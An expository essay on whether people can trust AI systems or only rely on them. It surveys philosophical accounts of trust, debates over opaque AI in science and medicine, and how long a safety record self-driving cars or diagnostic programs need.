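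Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI policy, gives a further reason for keeping responsibility with people. In *two minute statement on just ai* (2021), she argues that society can't enforce responsibility against artefacts, because designers can easily make them ignore any penalty. Fines deter human drivers because they want to keep their money, but fining a car would deter nobody unless its owner or manufacturer had to pay.

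Some indirect evidence supports the worry about responsibility. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, analysed roughly 100 sets of AI ethics guidelines. She found that they lump together trust in people, institutions and technology, and that they connect trustworthiness with so many good things that the word risks becoming a buzzword. They rarely treat who developed a system as relevant to trust. One would expect this if talk of trustworthy AI drew attention away from its makers. But Reinhardt also found guidelines that stress accountability and liability, so such talk hasn't had that effect everywhere.

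Researchers could test whether the word itself shifts blame by describing the same crash to two groups, calling the car "trustworthy" for one and "reliable" for the other, and comparing how much each group blamed the manufacturer. Ryan relies on examples and argument instead. His best point, that manufacturers should answer for their cars, holds whatever such a test found. Lawmakers can impose duties on manufacturers without settling whether trust in a machine is a category mistake.

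### Trusting the people behind the machine

The view also holds that people can trust those who design, test and oversee machines. Durán and Pozzi attribute a version of it to Margit Sutrop, who holds that trust in AI is really trust in its designers and developers. Ryan gives the example of the auction site eBay. Its users rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest products, but they trust the company, or the people in it, to protect them from fraud. If an algorithm harms a user, the developers or others who used it have broken her trust by failing to prevent the harm.

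On this view, the passenger relies on the car, but she may trust the engineers who decided when it could drive unsupervised, the testers who took it through road closures and the officials who licensed it. She therefore needs to find out whether these people deserve her trust. If she learned that the company had hidden earlier crashes, she would have good reason to watch the road, even after forty minutes of smooth driving.

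However, this half of the view is hard to combine with the claim that trust requires goodwill. A company that builds safe cars only because it fears lawsuits is very like Potter's employer, whose staff rely on him without trusting him. Most passengers also know nothing about how the engineers feel towards them. If trust requires goodwill, much of what people call trust in manufacturers is also only reliance. Hawley's account fits these cases better, because a company can make a public commitment and its customers can hold it to that commitment whatever its motives are. Philosophers disagree about whether this means trusting the company itself or the individuals in it, but on either reading the customers do not trust the car.

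A more serious problem is that honest people can build things they don't understand. The engineers may be careful, truthful and devoted to the passenger's safety, and still not know what the car will do at the next road closure.

### Science and the broken chain of trust

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that science already faces this difficulty. She starts from an idea widely accepted in social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge together. She calls it the necessary trust view. On this view, research teams divide up their work so thoroughly that no member can vouch for the whole result. A biologist who cannot check her colleague's statistics has to trust him not to invent data or steal her ideas. She also has to trust his value judgements, such as how much risk of a false alarm to accept in order to catch more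 real cases.

Scientists reduce the need for this trust by training each other, reviewing each other's papers and documenting their work so that others can check it later. They can't remove that need entirely, because somebody still has to do the reviewing and documenting honestly.

Scientists also use many instruments that they don't understand. On the necessary trust view, this is acceptable as long as someone who deserves trust understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. An astronomer can trust the makers of her telescope, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders.

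Koskinen argues that deep neural networks break the chain because they are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, even to their developers. No one can answer fully for a network's classifications, so a scientist's reliance on it is blind in a way that her reliance on the telescope was not.

One of her examples is a sticker designed by Tom Brown and colleagues. To a person it looks like a small, colourful jumble, but image classifiers label almost any photograph that contains it as a toaster. It isn't entirely clear why this works. A researcher would probably notice if software labelled a seagull as a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler error of the same kind.

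Treating the scientist and her software as a single knower might help. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that a tool can become part of a person's mind, and people don't inspect how their own memory works before they use it. Koskinen answers that science is stricter about this than everyday life. Historians know how memory fails, so they don't accept recollections as evidence without question. She allows that opacity is harmless when a network only suggests a hypothesis and scientists then test it by other means.

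### Human experts are opaque too

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, agrees that science needs trust between people but denies that opaque AI breaks that trust. He first points out that much AI used in science isn't opaque. Scientists can follow a simple decision tree from start to finish, and on well-structured data such models often do as well as neural networks.

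Peters's main objection is that Koskinen seems to require people to fully understand how a tool works inside before they can be responsible for it. Peters thinks it is enough to be able to design, monitor and control the tool so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Parents are commonly liable for the damage their three-year-old causes, even though they often have no idea why he does what he does and his brain is more complicated than any AI system. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions, which is absurd. Peters adds that Koskinen's standard would let developers excuse themselves by pointing to the opacity of their products.

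The example of the child does not fully support Peters's argument. Parents have to pay for a window their child breaks, but nobody would accept their word that the child had sorted a thousand photographs of birds correctly. Science needs people who can vouch for results, which is different from being responsible for damage.

Koskinen's reply of May 2024 draws much the same distinction, in passages that Peters quotes in his rejoinder. She says that developers can be morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for tools for which they can't take "informed epistemic responsibility", which removes the excuse Peters was worried about. For the trust that science needs, someone must be able to explain on request the basis of the classifications and the criteria for individual ones. Human scientists can do this despite their opaque minds, because they can make public everything others need to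 judge whether a conclusion is valid. Koskinen had already argued that a scientific justification doesn't have to describe the thinking that led to the claim. For instance, a mathematician may find a theorem in a dream, as long as the proof works on paper. She doubts that an explanation added to a network's output afterwards can play the same role.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She points to plaques in a particular region of the brain, mentions her training on thousands of scans and reports that her earlier diagnoses were highly accurate. Her colleagues accept these reasons even though she can't list everything that influenced her, and some of it may have been irrelevant. According to Peters, explanation software can already highlight the features that most influenced a network's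 output, and developers can check the result, for example by masking those features to see whether the network's performance drops. He admits that these methods may have a long way to go. He also suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, so AI-based research might deserve somewhat less trust than purely human research but still enough.

Peters is right that full understanding is too much to ask, and Koskinen's reply seems to concede this for human scientists. But the neuroradiologist's reasons are of different kinds. The plaques are evidence of the disease, and a second doctor can check them whether the neuroradiologist or software pointed them out. The neuroradiologist's training and accuracy are reasons to believe her even when nobody can check the particular scan. Koskinen's worry is most serious when a network sorts millions of images by features that nobody can name, because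 the scientist then has no evidence like the plaques to show her colleagues and can offer only the network's track record.

*Of opaque oracles*, a further reply to Koskinen in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, accepts this consequence. It uses the example of AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system if tests have convincingly established its reliability for the task and trustworthy researchers carried out those tests properly. People are still ultimately responsible, but for the tests and no longer for the system's inner workings.

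This is a reasonable repair for AlphaFold2, because laboratories can determine a protein's shape by experiment and compare it with the prediction. It also suits the positive half of the view, since the passenger can trust a tester who has never understood the car's network. It works less well for the value judgements that concern Koskinen. Testers can measure how often a classifier misses a tumour and decide whether that is acceptable. But if the classifier also does worse on scans from older machines, which poorer hospitals use, and nobody thought to test for this, no one has judged whether the difference is acceptable.

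## Accounts of trust that apply to machines

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that trust may not be limited to people, and that a climber who says she trusts her rope could mean it literally. Some of them define trust by what goes on in the person who trusts, so it doesn't matter that the rope has no feelings. Others look for a feature of machines that could replace goodwill or commitment.

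### Trust as no longer checking

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust in which a person stops questioning whether something can do its job. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't think about whether it will hold. Someone who trusts an online calendar goes to whatever event it lists without wondering whether the entry is right. Nguyen presents this as one kind of trust among others, so he can still accept that friends also depend on each other's goodwill.

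Unquestioning trust is compatible with a good deal of checking, provided the checking happens at another time. A careful climber inspects her rope on the ground and stops thinking about it on the wall, where worry would distract her. A passenger in a self-driving car will find this harder. The climber learns most of what she needs to know about the next hour from her inspection, but the car may meet a road closure unlike anything in its tests, and a passenger who has stopped questioning the car is badly placed to notice.

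Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, draws on Wittgenstein to argue that the most basic trust comes before a person can form justified beliefs, and that people place it in objects and their own senses as well as in each other. The passenger may trust the ground she walks on in this way, but hinge trust seems a poor description of her attitude to a car whose safety record she can look up.

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues defend a view close to Nguyen's, mainly for medicine. Durán and Pozzi report that, on this view, trust "involves economising on monitoring". A physician who receives treatment recommendations from an AI system first evaluates how well it performs, and after enough good results she considers it reliable. Once she is ready to use its recommendations without seeking further evidence about it, she has what Ferrario and colleagues call simple trust. She can have this without judging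 the system trustworthy overall. If she also judges it trustworthy, they call her trust paradigmatic.

The obvious objection is that reliance without monitoring is still only reliance. Durán and Pozzi ask why a physician who stops monitoring a system after confirming that it is reliable should be said to trust it rather than just rely on it. People rely on bridges for years without checking them. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this argument soon becomes a clash of intuitions. Philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust, so they have no agreed examples against which to test a definition.

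Once the physician stops checking the system's recommendations, she will miss errors she would have caught before, so she needs to know when to start checking again. Retraining an AI system changes how it works. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that a retrained system is still the same system only if it performs the same technical function and meets the same criteria of trustworthiness to a compatible degree. By this standard, an update that made the recommendations much worse could leave the physician with a different system under the old name, and her months of checking would be evidence about the earlier system.

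### Trust as handing over discretion

Philip Nickel thinks that trust includes an expectation about what ought to happen, which Ferrario and colleagues leave out. As Durán and Pozzi describe his account, people trust an AI system when they give it discretion, a "circumscribed authority" to settle certain questions, and expect both that it will work as intended and that it ought to.

Nickel's motivating case is a system that estimates how likely a patient is to need intensive care after surgery. A physician who lets the system make this estimate gives up some of her own authority to make it. She expects the system to do what its makers built it to do, in the sense that it should and not only that it probably will. The obligation to make sure that it works properly and respects values such as fairness falls on its designers and developers, not on the system. In Nickel's phrase, she trusts these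 people "through the AI application".

This fits autonomous machines better than the example of the rope does, because a rope makes no choices. The passenger names a destination and lets the car choose the lanes, so she relies on it to choose well but not to make any particular choice. The authority she gives it is also limited. If the car took her to a different airport, it would exceed that authority, however safely it drove.

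It is unclear whom or what the physician trusts in Nickel's account. If the designers have all the obligations, she seems to trust them, which is Sutrop's view. Durán and Pozzi raise this objection and note that Nickel leaves the question open. They add that his account, like Sutrop's, has trouble with systems whose behaviour the designers can't foresee.

Other philosophers try to show that people can trust the machine itself by attributing a minimal kind of agency to it. Georg Starke and colleagues use the example of the Berlin key, which a person can't remove from the lock without locking the door. They count the key as an agent in a weak sense because it helps get people to lock up, and they think an AI system qualifies too. But this agency is too weak to satisfy the skeptics, since nobody would hold the key responsible for a burglary. Durán and Pozzi also doubt that such a minimal agent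 could meet the expectations that come with trust.

### Obligations that come from functions

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, attribute obligations to the machine itself. They observe that it makes sense to ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer could be yes or no even if cars have no goodwill or character. They conclude that accounts based on such traits are too human-centred.

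Hawley's account looks more promising, because commitments don't require any particular motive. One might say that a machine is committed to whatever its designers intended it to do. Simion and Kelp reply with the example of a cancer-detecting AI that can't recognise the most ordinary tumours because of a flaw in its design. It works as designed and so keeps all its "commitments", but it is plainly less trustworthy than a system that finds those tumours. Hawley also holds that people can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments they might not keep, but a car that avoided commitments by never accepting a trip request would not be trustworthy.

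Simion and Kelp's own account is that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and that a machine's obligations come from its functions. A machine can have functions of two kinds:

- A *design function* comes from what the designer meant the thing to do. Failed inventions have design functions too.
- An *etiological function* comes from a history of success. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which benefited the animals that had them and helps to explain why there are still hearts.

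A kitchen knife has both a design function and an etiological function, since its maker meant it to cut and knives are still around partly because they cut well. If the two conflict, Simion and Kelp say the etiological function takes priority. This gives the right answer about the cancer detector. Systems of its kind continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so it ought to recognise them, whatever it was designed to do.

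The account also gives a reason for the items on official lists of what makes AI trustworthy. An AI that scores people's credit should be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. Simion and Kelp think a diagnostic AI may need to give patients much less explanation, because most patients would understand little of it.

A machine that works well for a bad purpose is a harder case. Suppose a company designs a loan-comparison program to steer borrowers towards whichever loan pays the company the most commission, and it always does. If the program's only function is the one it was designed for, it meets all its obligations and is therefore trustworthy. Simion and Kelp can avoid this result if such programs have survived because they saved borrowers money. The program would then have an overriding obligation to find cheap loans, which it fails to meet.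 But such programs may have survived because the commissions paid for them. The function the program gets from this history would then match its design function, and it would count as highly trustworthy, though no borrower should use it.

Simion and Kelp could insist that only benefits to users create etiological functions. That wouldn't be enough, because the program would still have and fulfil its design function. They also say that which tasks matter when we call something trustworthy depends partly on the speakers' interests, and borrowers are interested in cheap loans. But if finding cheap loans isn't one of the program's functions, it breaks no obligation by finding expensive ones.

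The philosopher J. Adam Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, responds that Simion and Kelp "largely succeed". He calls his objections quibbles, but his worry concerns their central idea, that a machine's obligations come from its functions. He thinks this idea gives exactly the right result in certain central cases. The cancer detector seems to be one, because its purpose is also what patients need from it. The loan program shows what can happen when a system's purpose differs from what people need from it.

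One proposal in the published discussion of their paper derives a machine's obligations from its role in a social practice. Anyone who advises borrowers ought to serve the borrowers' interests, so a program that takes over the job ought to as well. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) instead requires the technology to be reliable and the other agents involved to be trustworthy. The loan program fails either test. Both proposals are less simple than looking only at what the machine is for, but the added complexity seems justified.

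### Trust in a contract

Alon Jacovi and colleagues, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, avoid the problem of bad purposes by requiring any claim about trust to specify what the machine is trusted *to do*. They call this the contract, and it may be written down or implied. An AI system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system with respect to the contract if she believes it can keep it and accepts being vulnerable to what the system does. Trust also requires that she see some risk. A borrower could therefore trust the loan program to list real loans but distrust it to list the cheapest ones.

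Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model's correctness means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a credit-scoring program is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, and an explanation shows that it does better for some groups of applicants than for others. The explanation doesn't make the program more accurate, but it gives a loan officer a better idea of when to believe it.

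They call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a program because its interface looks good. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so she may often be right. But she would trust the model just as much if it got worse behind the same interface, so her trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. They cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

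Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Trust is *intrinsic* when the user understands how the system actually reasons and finds that this matches her own idea of good reasoning for the task. A doctor who supports her advice with respectable studies earns trust in this way. A layperson with no idea how an expert should approach a problem can't have intrinsic trust in even a very simple model. *Extrinsic* trust comes from how the system behaves, as when a doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. It requires a good evaluation as well as a good system, because a test supports trust only if it resembles the situations in which people will rely on the system. The evidence can come from expert opinion, performance in actual use or test sets.

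Jacovi and colleagues propose a test of whether people's trust in a system is warranted, since asking people if they trust it can't show this. Researchers measure people's trust, change how trustworthy the system really is, and measure their trust again. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

Researchers could apply this to the passenger's car in a driving simulator, where the contract is that the car will notice closed lanes. Volunteers ride along a simulated freeway while trying to finish a report. The researchers ask them how far they trust the car to notice a closure and record how often they look up. The researchers then secretly make the software much worse at recognising cones, without changing the smooth ride or the dashboard, and repeat the measurements. If the volunteers' answers and glances stay the same, their trust in this contract was unwarranted,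 even if the original car drove well. If they become warier after the car clips some cones, at least part of their trust was extrinsic and warranted.

The length of the ride affects the result. On forty minutes of open road, the worse car would behave exactly like the better one, so nobody's trust could change.

The test can also miss good grounds for trust that come from institutions. Suppose a volunteer trusts the car because a careful regulator has licensed it. If the researchers damage the software after the licence is issued, her trust will stay the same and the test will class it as unwarranted. But if the regulator would have refused to license the damaged car, her trust does depend on how good the car is. To detect this, the researchers would have to damage the software before the inspection. Jacovi and colleagues' definition allows for this, since it requires only that changing the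 system could in theory change the trust, but a quick laboratory version of the test would miss it.

Their distinction between trust and reliance is less convincing. They use "trust" only when users attribute intentions to the machine, and call the rest reliance. Two passengers could therefore look away from the road equally often and on the same evidence, yet only one would count as trusting the car, because she thinks it wants to get her home. The test still works equally well for both.

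### Zanotti's case for "trustworthy AI"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, has called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues defend the idea as useful because it lets people assess more than how well an algorithm performs. The expert group's guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including privacy, fairness and human oversight, and accuracy comes under only one of them, technical robustness and safety.

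In testing, software that detects skin cancer has matched and often beaten human doctors. But some systems have performed significantly worse on dark skin, and the opacity of these systems makes it hard to say who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Someone who looked only at the overall test results would miss both problems.

Zanotti and colleagues therefore distinguish trust in AI from trust in people. Both require reliability and something more, and both give a vulnerable person some guarantee in a risky situation. Between people, the extra element may be goodwill or a moral obligation, while with AI it consists of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy, none of which requires the machine to have motives. The account doesn't extend to lifts and thermostats, because AI systems act with more autonomy and make or shape decisions that affect people's lives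 more.

A skeptic could widen the meaning of "reliable" to include these ethical features. Zanotti and colleagues reply that this would encourage people to treat ethics as a problem that designers can solve by technical means, which could remove responsibility from humans. They also say that reliance can hardly capture risk and vulnerability. Neither reply is very strong. A list of features for trustworthy AI could encourage the same purely technical approach, and a climber who relies on her rope is both at risk and vulnerable.

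Reliance can also cover more than Zanotti and colleagues allow. Software that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and a patient can rely on a clinic's software to keep her photographs private as well as to find tumours. She needs to say *what* she is relying on it to do, and Jacovi and colleagues give the same advice about trust. Zanotti and colleagues have a stronger case if their point is about how people usually understand the word. Engineers who hear "reliable" may well think of accuracy in tests, and a broader term could remind them to ask about privacy and about which patients the software works for.

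### What turns on the dispute

On the question of when to rely on a machine, the dispute between these accounts and Ryan, who thinks people can only rely on AI, is mostly about words. Ryan could accept any reason they give the passenger to look away from the road. In an ordinary car, the strong disposition Simion and Kelp describe, to do what the machine is for, is much the same as what Ryan calls reliability. Jacovi and colleagues' test is just as useful with "reliance" in place of "trust" throughout. After a crash, Nickel and Ryan would both hold the people responsible for the car answerable. Simion and Kelp could add that the car itself had failed an obligation, but the passenger would still have to take her complaint to the company, since the car can't pay damages or explain itself.

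The disagreement about what trust means is less a matter of wording when an organisation makes trust a goal. Suppose a hospital wants its doctors to trust a diagnostic system and also to check each of its results. On Jacovi and colleagues' account, a doctor can do both, because believing that the system is capable doesn't rule out checking it. On Ferrario and colleagues' account, the two aims are incompatible, because a doctor who trusts the system is ready to stop checking it. A manager who spoke only of reliance, not trust, would have to say how much checking she wanted, which is what the doctors need to know.

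Using the word "trust" for machines might also affect how people treat each other. According to Durán and Pozzi, Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt worry that talk of trusting AI could erode the deeper, moral trust that patients place in doctors. This worry is partly a prediction about patients, so it needs evidence from patients as well as an analysis of the concept of trust. Durán and Pozzi also cite Jonathan Tallant, who regards efforts to promote trust in automated cars as marketing.

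The accounts differ most clearly over machines like the loan program. A regulator who awarded a "trustworthy AI" label to systems that fulfil their functions might have to give the program one, but a regulator who followed Zanotti and colleagues could refuse because the program manipulates its users. A "reliable AI" label would be true but dangerously incomplete, because the program is reliable at earning commissions. Under any of these labels, a borrower would need to know what the regulator had tested the program to do, and for whose benefit.

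## The view that a tested record is enough

A regulator can learn what a program does without learning how it works, by giving it cases whose right answers she already knows and counting its mistakes. Some philosophers think that enough of this evidence, properly gathered, is all anyone needs before relying on a machine. On their view, a passenger in a self-driving car needs to know how often it has passed cones safely and whether the people who counted were careful and honest, but not why it steers around the cones.

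### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek worked out a version of this view, called computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They began with process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Their example is Peter, who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because he has counted. Counting small numbers is usually reliable, so his belief is justified. Likewise, researchers are justified in believing the results of a computer simulation if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning.

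Suppose two hospitals use the same program, which is very good at finding breast cancer on mammograms. One hospital tested it for a year, and the other bought it without looking at any evidence that it worked. On the simplest form of reliabilism, doctors at both hospitals are justified in believing the program's results, because it is equally reliable in both. But only the first hospital's reliance is warranted, because only that hospital has evidence that the program is reliable.

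Durán and Pozzi call this evidence reliability indicators and sort it into three kinds:

- *Technical performance* covers how developers collected the data, wrote the code and tested the result.
- *Computer-based scientific practice* covers how the system puts accepted theories and principles to work, and how researchers use it.
- *Social construction of scientific beliefs* covers the testing and argument through which wider communities come to accept a system and its outputs.

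To judge technical performance, the first hospital would look at how many cancers the program misses and how many false alarms it raises. It would also ask how the testers knew which women had cancer. If they took a radiologist's opinion as the right answer, the program was marked correct whenever it repeated her mistakes. Biopsies and later check-ups are better evidence. The program's overall accuracy is almost useless, because if six in every thousand women screened have cancer, a program that labels everyone healthy is right 99.4% of the time. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that gives outputs of scientific value "more often than not", which is far too weak for screening unless "scientific value" already rules out a program that labels everyone healthy.

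To assess scientific practice, the hospital would check what the developers counted as cancer. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient. A program that finds them all could score very well and still lead to many needless operations. Durán and Pozzi mention a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95%. They call it reliable because its predictions are accurate, though they say a judge still couldn't trust it. But their own second indicator gives a reason to doubt its reliability too. No accepted science connects the curve of a mouth with crime, so the network may have picked up some other difference between the two sets of photographs.

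For the third indicator, the hospital would find out whether independent teams had tested the program and what its critics had found. Durán and Pozzi give the example of BenevolentAI, a company whose drug-discovery system identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team that had proposed it agreed that those patients needed caution. The researchers could debate this without examining the algorithm, because baricitinib was an existing drug with known side effects. Critics have less evidence to examine with a mammogram program, since each output concerns one woman and most outputs are never debated in print.

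### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that people who require explanations from medical AI hold it to a standard that medicine itself doesn't meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still give lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it works. In both cases they had good evidence that patients got better. *Justifiability and AI* makes the same point about paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although nobody fully understands how it works.

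London also thinks explanations can mislead doctors. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a doctor who prefers treatments with a satisfying explanation may pass over one that works better. This is a strong argument against requiring a full account of the mechanism before anyone may use a diagnostic program.

The comparison with drugs is a weaker argument for relying on a program with a good test score. A drug trial measures whether patients do better, while an accuracy test measures whether the program's answers match the right diagnoses. A program could find more tumours without helping anyone if the tumours are harmless or doctors ignore its warnings. A hospital could find out whether the program helps patients by running a randomised trial, as it would for a drug.

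Paracetamol is also still the molecule that researchers tested decades ago, but a program may change with its next update. Doctors know a good deal about the drug's limits, including that an overdose damages the liver, even though they can't fully explain how a normal dose relieves pain. It would be equally useful to know whether the mammogram program fails on blurred images.

Some lawmakers and researchers already favour testing. According to *Beyond Explainability* (2025), the EU's AI Act and the US Federal Reserve's guidance on risky models both mandate testing and validation, and China requires validation reports for high-risk systems. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want qualified experts to certify AI systems by checking their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of trying to explain them afterwards. *On the practical,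 ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects published arguments, including one that clinicians don't necessarily need a detailed explanation of each recommendation if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable. This leaves open how much testing should satisfy clinicians.

### Baron, Fan and Robertson

In 2025 three philosophers disagreed in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* about whether people can properly trust AI that nobody can explain. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) accepts that some kinds of trust require an explanation. He gives the example of a cat sitter in an ABC interview, *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). If the owner's trust includes a belief that the sitter acts out of goodwill, the owner needs to understand her reasons for acting.

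Like Ryan, Baron thinks it is a mistake to trust current AI in this way. The kinds of trust that suit AI are more modest. One is to stop questioning a system, as Nguyen's climber does with her rope. Another is to give it discretion over certain decisions, as in Nickel's account. Baron argues that neither requires an explanation, and concludes that explainability isn't necessary for the kinds of trust in AI that matter.

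This depends on Baron's claim that people can reasonably *rely* on a system without an explanation. Testers can compare a program's diagnoses with the diseases that patients turn out to have, and repeat this in America, Australia and Europe to see whether its accuracy holds up, all without looking inside the program. Baron adds that the system needn't be explainable even in principle. He imagines someone finding an alien device in a field and discovering that it is very good at recommending recipes. After using it for long enough, the finder can reasonably rely on it, though no human knows how it works.

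Ning Fan disagrees, arguing in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* that these systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, replies that Baron's case is stronger than Fan thinks. Robertson describes Baron as claiming that people can appropriately trust unexplainable AI "given a sound inductive basis", and the disagreement probably depends on this condition. Fan's conclusion follows if opacity prevents anyone from ever having a sound basis for predicting a system's performance. But if opacity only makes such a basis harder to get, Baron can accept that and ask for more evidence.

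Induction is usually harder than it is with the alien device. The device's owner eats each dinner the same evening and judges it by her own taste, and a bad recipe ruins only one meal. But a cancer that the mammogram program misses may go undetected for years, while the program reads many thousands more scans. Even with recipes, a hundred good dinners made from supermarket vegetables would be very little evidence that the device can avoid poisonous mushrooms if it one day suggests wild ones.

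Baron accepts that explanations make it easier to rely on a system. He also suggests that society might be better off in the long run if it used only systems it understood, even if they were somewhat less efficient. That would be a political reason to demand explanations, and it is compatible with his view that a person can reasonably rely on a system without an explanation.

### How long a record has to be

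If a system hasn't failed yet, it is fairly simple to work out how much its record shows. Suppose it fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a clean run of *n* cases would be surprising, and a tester who sees one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. Setting the chance equal to 5% gives

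*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

To be confident that the program misses fewer than 1% of cancers, the hospital needs to see it find 300 cancers in a row. With six cancers per thousand women, that means about 50,000 mammograms. If the program misses one, the hospital needs to test it on about 474 cancers instead of 300.

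The passenger's own experience shows much less. In forty minutes at 60 miles per hour she has covered 40 miles, which rules out only a car that makes dangerous mistakes more often than about once every 13 miles. A car that made one every 20 miles on average would still have about one chance in seven of giving her the same smooth ride.

Deaths are so rare that testing for them takes far longer. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND studied the problem in 2016. They calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

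Many safe fleets would fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only about a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Even a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would fail about a quarter of the time. After a death, a fleet needs a longer record to support the same conclusion.

### What driverless-car records show

Testers can learn more quickly from less serious crashes because they are more common. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January of that year. They reported 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence that the cars were safer in that respect on the roads where they drove.

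The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the average human rate, about 0.6 deaths would be expected over 56.7 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a slightly better than even chance of causing none. Drawing conclusions about deaths from the injury data requires assuming that the cars avoid both to a similar degree. That is plausible, but it would not hold for a car that was excellent in ordinary traffic and very occasionally drove into a closed lane at high speed.

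Waymo has published larger totals since then. More miles will make the estimates more precise, but more miles of the same kind won't solve every problem. The 2025 comparison covered surface streets, so it provides little evidence about how the passenger's car will behave on a freeway. Its miles also came from more than one version of the software. The result depends on which human drivers the researchers chose for comparison and on an estimate of how many crashes those drivers never reported. That is one reason to want people outside the company to check the work.

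### Which record applies to the next case

Every new case belongs to many groups, and a system may have a different record in each. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference class problem. Suppose a woman with dense breast tissue and an implant has a mammogram. The program has found 97% of all cancers, 90% of those in dense tissue, and all ten of those in women with implants. The narrower groups resemble her more closely, but they include fewer cases and so provide less evidence. Even finding all ten cancers in women with implants rules out only miss rates above about 26%.

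Her doctor can't tell which group to use just by counting results. The doctor might decide that the implant matters because it can hide tissue from the X-rays, but she knows this from radiology, not from the program's record. People who rely on a record therefore need some knowledge of what makes cases alike. Computational reliabilism can allow for this, since its second indicator includes the science of the field.

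Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that a record of past success can't by itself justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable. The success of deep learning as a whole can't justify that belief, because nobody knows how many attempts to train a model have failed, and those failures would be weak evidence about a particular model anyway. Scientists instead test the particular model on cases they held back from training. But they usually draw these cases at random from the same source as the training cases, so a good score shows only that the model can handle more cases from that source.

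Duede thinks this isn't enough, partly because training often produces many models that do equally well on the test but behave very differently in use. Suppose two mammogram programs each find 97% of cancers in tests. One responds to the shape of tumours, while the other responds partly to faint marks left by the hospital's old scanner, which was used for women already suspected of having cancer. The hospital can't tell the two apart until it replaces the scanner. If it could see what each program responded to, it could choose the right one beforehand, but deep learning models are usually too opaque for this.

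His other reason is that unusual events are often more common than people expect. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme cases turn up much more often than they would on a bell curve. On any given day, a car is unlikely to meet a loose horse, a mattress in the fast lane, or a man carrying a mirror. But there are so many unlikely things it could meet that it will keep encountering ones that no test included. Duede concludes that scientists who have only a test score may have underestimated the risk, not that deep learning models are unreliable.

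Software updates cause a similar problem. If every update reset a car's record, a manufacturer that updated its cars monthly would need 275,000 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a month, to complete 275 million miles between updates. But engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and study the differences. This lets them carry over much of the old record, as long as the recordings include the kinds of situation that the update affected. An engineer who knew exactly what the update changed could choose more suitable recordings.

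### Instruments and experts

People rely on thermometers and doctors without checking every reading or diagnosis, for reasons that go beyond a record of past successes. Duede argues that these reasons can't apply to deep learning.

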